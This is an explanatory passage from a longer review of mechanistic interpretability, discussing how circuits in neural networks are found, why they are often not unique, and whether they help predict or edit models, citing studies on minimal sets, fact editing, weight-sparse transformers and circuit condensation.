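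The method trains a program to propose sets, which a test accepts or rejects. It assumes that the test is monotonic, meaning that if a set passes, every larger set containing it also passes. A passing set therefore covers itself and those larger sets, and each proposal earns credit only for the sets that no other proposal in the same batch covers. If a batch for the OR network contains {A}, {B} and {A, B}, then {A} and {B} earn credit and {A, B} earns none. This steers the program toward minimal sets while still allowing it to propose more than one.

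On logic problems with 16 to 19 known minimal sets, the method found 67% of them, while the best competing learning methods found 24%. Tsui and colleagues also applied it to exam questions in ten subjects, with the 476 attention heads and MLPs of Qwen3-1.7B as the possible components of a circuit. It found about nine circuits per subject. One subject had 14 circuits, which together used 189 components, but only 7 of those components appeared in all 14.

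Unlike a single circuit, a complete family shows which components are individually necessary (those in every circuit) and which are relevant in Couch and Harbecke's sense (those in at least one), provided the test is monotonic. But if the search missed any circuits, the number of necessary components could be lower than 7 and the number of relevant ones higher than 189. Tsui and colleagues also acknowledge that the test isn't always monotonic in Qwen, so they checked only that no single component could be removed from a circuit.

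The circuits also matched the full model much better on the original questions than on new ones. To pass, a circuit had to score at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means behaving like the full model and 0 means doing no better than the model with every component replaced. On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits averaged 0.38. Some of the variety among them may therefore come from fitting particular questions rather than from alternative mechanisms in the model.

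A complete list of minimal sets can also be too long to be useful. If any 5 of 12 interchangeable neurons are enough to flip an answer, as in the additive example from an earlier section, the list has 792 entries, which can all be described as "any five of these twelve neurons."

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest an approach that uses less computation: run several searches and keep the connections that most of them find. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. It filters out connections that a single search finds by chance, but it can also filter out redundant parts. If three components are each sufficient and three searches each return a different one, no component has a majority and the combined circuit is empty.

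Mahale proposes instead that analysts report what share of all defensible analyses supports the most common conclusion, and that the conclusion be accepted as evidence only if that share is high, such as 80% or 95%. For the Mary-and-John statements, the share was 41%. A regulator wouldn't need to decide which analysis is correct, but someone would still have to decide which analyses to count, and the share depends on that decision. Mahale's own total is weighted toward circuits chosen by removal tests, because few circuits passed the other thresholds.

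### An input that does nothing

Another response is to run more tests on the network, as in the proof for the OR network, but this won't always produce a unique answer. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed every interchange intervention on the matched variables.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple case in which such tests go wrong. A model has two inputs, P and Q, that are always equal, and it computes its output from P alone. The post shows that an explanation in which the output comes from Q can still count as a valid causal abstraction of the model, meaning that interventions on the explanation's intermediate variables match interventions on the model. This is possible because the definition never requires changing P without changing Q.

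The post's author argues that giving the right output for every input that can occur doesn't make the explanation good enough, because interpretability is supposed to find out how a model computes its outputs, not just what they are. If P and Q ever differed, the explanation would make a wrong prediction because it has the mechanism wrong.

In the comments, one reader suggests restricting the explanation to cases where P = Q. The author answers that this would make its predictions correct but not make it a good account of the mechanism. Another reader points out that no finite set of inputs can guarantee an explanation, since one can always construct a model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on another. The author agrees but says the main problem is the mistaken mechanism, not the failure to generalize.

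Researchers can find out whether a neural network uses P or Q by changing them separately, but this puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The same is true of the OR network, where A and B are always equal until someone intervenes. Researchers often avoid such states because the network's response to them may be unrepresentative. But interventions that keep P equal to Q can't show which one the model uses, so researchers have to accept some unnatural combinations or leave the question open.

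### One true mechanism or a model for a purpose?

A realist about mechanisms thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not our tests can identify it. The OR network supports this view, because B is active whenever A is, yet the circuit {A} leaves B out. On this view, {A} and {B} tie only because the tests are too weak, and better tests did recover both components.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic position that a network has no single correct explanation. Researchers first choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Given these choices, the network determines which explanation is best. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them. For the OR network, if they use only the ordinary faithfulness test, they should report that either pathway is enough.

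The paper argues that realists, who believe there is one true algorithm, can accept this procedure too. They still need evidence that favors one candidate over its rivals, and claiming to have found the true algorithm is premature until the tests can provide that evidence.

Pragmatists can also question whether uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. In the dispute about dormant pathways, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made a related point as part of their reply, arguing that their explanation still allowed researchers to predict and control the model.

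The analogy with physics is weaker for components than for algorithms. We can check whether B is active and connected to the output, so {A} and {A, B} aren't just two ways of describing the same thing. But when two different sets of logic gates both match a network's activations, it is less clear what further fact would make one of them correct.

The purpose of an explanation also affects what it can leave out. An engineer who wants to shrink the OR network can keep {A} and delete B, but one who wants to disable the behavior has to know about both A and B. Researchers could abuse this freedom by choosing questions that favor the explanation they already prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent this and only requires researchers to state which question they chose, so that readers can take it into account.

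Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare mechanisms without first choosing a description of either one. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't seem to matter, then check whether the internal activations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other model's variants. A score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison.

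They first tried it on transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models running the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the two that count. On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

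Researchers who use this approach still have to choose a circuit, though they don't have to choose among thousands of possible readings of it. Sun and Toneva made the variants for the Mary-and-John task by altering components outside the circuits that other researchers had published. If a different circuit would have passed the same tests, some of the components they treated as irrelevant may belong to it.

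## Does passing these tests help anyone understand, predict or change a model?

Pragmatists hold that a good explanation is one that serves its purpose. People usually want a circuit to help them understand how a network arrives at its answers, predict what it will do on new inputs, or change what it does. A circuit can be necessary, sufficient and minimal and still help little with any of these.

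### Understanding and the hiker's boulder

Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. A boulder rolls down a mountain toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

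We can turn the story into a small network. R is 1 if the boulder rolls, D copies R because the hiker ducks when it does, and the output is D OR NOT R. These are the results when the boulder rolls:

| Ablated | R | D | Output (1 = survives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R and D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ducking (D) is necessary for the hiker to survive (output 1), but the boulder (R) isn't. The output is also 1 when both are ablated, so the smallest sufficient circuit is empty. None of the three criteria picks out R, yet we can't explain why the hiker ducked without mentioning the boulder.

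Mueller cites conditions from Halpern which guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. In one version, A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C must run through B. The hiker's case fails the second requirement because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Mueller expects most neurons and attention heads to fail it too, since there are usually many paths between two distant components. The whole residual stream meets this requirement, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

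Mueller's case study shows what a circuit can leave out for this reason. Samuel Marks and colleagues had studied how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items labeled 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit was made of features, simpler patterns that a second network learns to extract from a component's activations. It combined two mechanisms, one that copies elements of earlier lists and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism began at a "next in sequence" feature in layer 3 that had no incoming connections, so the circuit didn't show how the model computes that feature.

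Mueller reran the same method, but looked for what affects that feature's activation instead of what affects the model's answer. The new circuit contained the missing steps. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, those in layer 1 detect series of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 detect increasing series. A parallel chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. The result also showed that the feature's label was too broad, because the feature responds mainly to numerical sequences rather than to sequences in general.

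This is one example, and Mueller named the features by hand after looking at what activates them and which outputs they change. But it shows that an analyst can recover earlier steps by applying the same test to a different behavior.

Tracing a feature's causes makes the circuit longer, and doing this for every feature would soon produce a graph too large to read. The new circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the text Mueller used more than how the model counts. Mueller suggests that someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the parts that affect the output, while someone who wants to know how it will generalize needs at least some of the earlier steps. Minimality suits the first person better, because by that criterion an additional step is a defect unless the circuit fails without it.

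### Predicting what a model will do on new inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internals reveal how it will generalize. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Either of two rules gave the right answer for every training string: accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or accept only properly nested strings. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such data. The researchers then used strings like ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, to find out which rule each model had learned.

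To predict the rule from familiar strings alone, they looked for an attention head that, at the end of a string, treats positions where closing parentheses have outnumbered opening ones differently from all other positions. A model would need to make this distinction to check nesting. Of the models with two or three layers that had such a head, 96% went on to reject most of the wrongly ordered strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

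A model's size and training settings can predict whether it follows the nesting rule even better than its heads can. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a model that follows the rule above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor based on heads scored 0.85, and the one based on size and training settings scored 0.95. For models with a combination of settings that the predictors had never seen, however, the heads predicted better, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.54 for size and settings.

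Li and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The patterns therefore failed the usual necessity test, even though they had predicted the models' behavior on unfamiliar strings.

On the unfamiliar strings, the same ablation had large effects in both directions. It made models with one type of nesting head follow the nesting rule less and models with another type follow it more, so heads of the second type had been counteracting the rule they accompany. This second finding holds only when researchers classify heads by what they do on the unfamiliar strings. If they classify heads on familiar strings, as they must to make a prediction, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule.

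A second experiment gives a clearer example of a pattern that predicts behavior without causing it. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The models could have learned to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

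In 59 of the models, a head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed average performance on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

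A component therefore doesn't have to be necessary to be a useful sign of how a model will behave on new inputs. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair can indicate a different response to painkillers without causing it. But they could check that their sign was reliable only because they could measure how hundreds of models behaved on the new inputs. An analyst with one large model usually doesn't have such a set of models, and would have to rely on an argument about why the sign and the behavior go together.

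The experiments also show a weakness in ordinary necessity tests. Across the parenthesis models, an ablation's effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backups compensate for the ablated part on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a part that looks dispensable during testing may be important in the cases that researchers most want to predict.

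Causal evidence may still be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which features that cause a behavior predicted errors on new kinds of input better than features that don't cause it. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge for interpretability.

### Changing a model

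In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that researchers should edit a fact where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it reproduced correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, restored the original activations in a few neighboring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

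They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that adjusts the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should succeed more often in layers with large tracing effects. In most layers the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and in layer 6, ROME's usual target, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

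These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Edits succeeded almost completely in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even when Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning.

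Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, while an edit only has to override that information, which it can do in a layer before or after the ones that normally carry it. They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

Conversely, a successful edit does not show where a behavior is located. Researchers had identified attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and changing those heads' activations made a model more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best changes to those heads and to 16 heads chosen at random. Changing the random heads often worked just as well. The selected heads had seemed more important than others when earlier researchers used cruder changes.

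Localization has helped with editing when researchers located a step in the calculation instead of an effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, including which sports athletes play, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that such models look up an athlete's sport in certain MLP layers, then extract it in later ones to form an answer. Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by checking where a simple classifier could first read the sport from the model's activations.

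Guo and colleagues then retrained only the lookup layers to make the model give a different sport. They compared the result with retraining the whole model and with editing the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing and similar methods. Choosing parameters by their effect on the output often worked no better than retraining the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup layers lasted better. The old answer was harder to elicit with multiple-choice questions, and when the model was retrained on half of the original facts, it recovered less of the other half.

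Guo and colleagues argue that methods based on the output favor the extraction step because it directly affects the answer. Editing that step leaves the stored fact in place, so another prompt can still reach it. For facts that don't fall into a few categories like sports, they found the lookup layers by measuring which MLPs affect the answer through the extraction components. Mueller similarly traced the causes of an intermediate step in Pythia-70M.

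Researchers still can't easily tell in advance when local edits are worthwhile. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people correcting AI agents to locate the computations behind the agents' mistakes. It then compared editing at those locations with imitation training in five model families. One success replicated, but no low-compute measurement predicted before training which approach would work better, and the better approach could differ between two training runs of the same model.

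### Models trained to have small circuits

The networks discussed so far were already trained before anyone tried to explain them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to be easier to explain. During training on Python code, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

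The models were tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that kept the average loss at 0.15 when everything outside it was replaced with its average over the training data. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

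The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Gao and colleagues also tested for necessity and found that ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance. Their sufficiency test was more lenient, because they rescaled and shifted each circuit's final scores to fit the task before measuring the loss. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a component outside the circuit may take any value it had during training, not just its average. That test resembles the requirement that Hadad and colleagues used to restore monotonicity.

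The best evidence that these circuits aid prediction comes from a task in which the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if a comment before it contains unmatched open brackets.

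Both predictions were right for the full model as well as the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, although this doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism. The predictions came from knowing that one component takes an average, and a list of the necessary and sufficient components would not have produced them. Finding a small circuit made this easier to learn, because Gao and colleagues could work out each of the three circuits they interpreted in about a day.

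Even here, the published diagram is simpler than the model. A second attention layer repeats and amplifies the nesting signal, but Gao and colleagues removed it by hand and strengthened the first signal to compensate. This makes the calculation easier to follow but omits a redundant part that could matter if the first layer were damaged.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. It also notes that one weight may take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A weight's role in one task may therefore be only part of what it does.

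### Shrinking the circuit in an existing model

*Circuit Condensation* retrains a trained model to perform one behavior through fewer connections. Each round removes the connections that seem least important, then trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. The procedure keeps these removals only if task accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and the model still predicts other text nearly as well.

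The study applied this to four behaviors in eight models and found circuits with between 3 and 1,976 connections. In 30 of the 32 combinations, these circuits were smaller than those a leading search method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without retraining, the same pruning procedure gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from searching it better.

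Because each circuit still had to reproduce the behavior, sufficiency was a condition of every cut. To test necessity, the study removed each finished circuit and, for comparison, an equal number of random connections. These are the median accuracies:

| Behavior | Intact | Circuit removed | Random connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John task | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
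| Copying a repeated sequence | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Argument names in Python documentation | 100% | 0% | 97% |

On the Mary-and-John task, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so removal eliminated the behavior. On the agreement task, accuracy fell below guessing because the replacement activations came from prompts with the opposite answer.

Some circuits were also small enough to check exactly for minimality. *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset of connections in 19 circuits with at most 13 connections each. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked, seven had one to three unnecessary connections, and the remaining one had 12 connections when 3 were enough. The corresponding circuits in the unmodified models were all too large to check this way.

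The study then tested whether the circuits could predict the original model's mistakes. It ranked prompts by how strongly a circuit favored the right answer, and scored the ranking by how often a prompt the original model got wrong fell below one it got right. The median score over 11 combinations was 0.89 for the condensed circuits and 0.65 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified models.

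But the comparison is less favorable if the unmodified models' circuits can be as large as the task requires. These circuits had a median of 0.98, though four of the 11 contained every connection in the network and so predicted its mistakes perfectly by definition. In the other seven combinations, the larger circuits still predicted mistakes better every time, with a median of 0.93 against 0.83 for the condensed ones.

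This is also a weaker prediction than the one about brackets. Researchers have to run the circuit on each prompt to get a ranking, and if they can do that, they can usually run the original model and see its answer. The scores are better understood as evidence of how closely a circuit resembles the model.

### Which model does the circuit explain?

*Circuit Condensation* acknowledges that the condensed circuits describe a model with an adapter, but we may still learn something about the original model from them. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. Their connections also already seemed important before the retraining. A circuit found by the usual search in the unmodified model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8% expected by chance.

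However, retraining changed what the components send through the shared connections, so the two models may still calculate differently. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the Mary-and-John task had 58 connections. A circuit from the original model, cut to the same size, performed at chance in two of three runs, so a circuit that small was usually not sufficient in that model.

The study also tested how well Wang and colleagues' published account of the task predicts the effect of changing the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. The answer changed as predicted 93% of the time in the condensed, retrained circuit, 74% in a circuit of equal accuracy from the unmodified model, and 65% in the whole unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore fits the account better than the model Wang and colleagues were describing. Some of the difference may come from size, since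 a large network has more routes that can preserve the original answer despite the change.

The condensed circuit kept all three main name mover heads but dropped three of the eight backup heads. In total, it lacked 9 of the 26 heads in the published circuit. Someone who used the condensed circuit to judge how well the original GPT-2 small withstands damage would underestimate the model's redundancy.

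The circuits found in weight-sparse models explain those models, but most people want to understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model with four layers, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results show that a signal found in the sparse model can control the ordinary one, but they don't show that both models compute it in the same way.

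One could also avoid the question by using the easily explained model in place of the original. The condensed models perform moderately worse than the originals. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a median of 9% on Wikipedia articles, and their accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Each was condensed for only one behavior. A single weight-sparse model has compact circuits for many behaviors, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.
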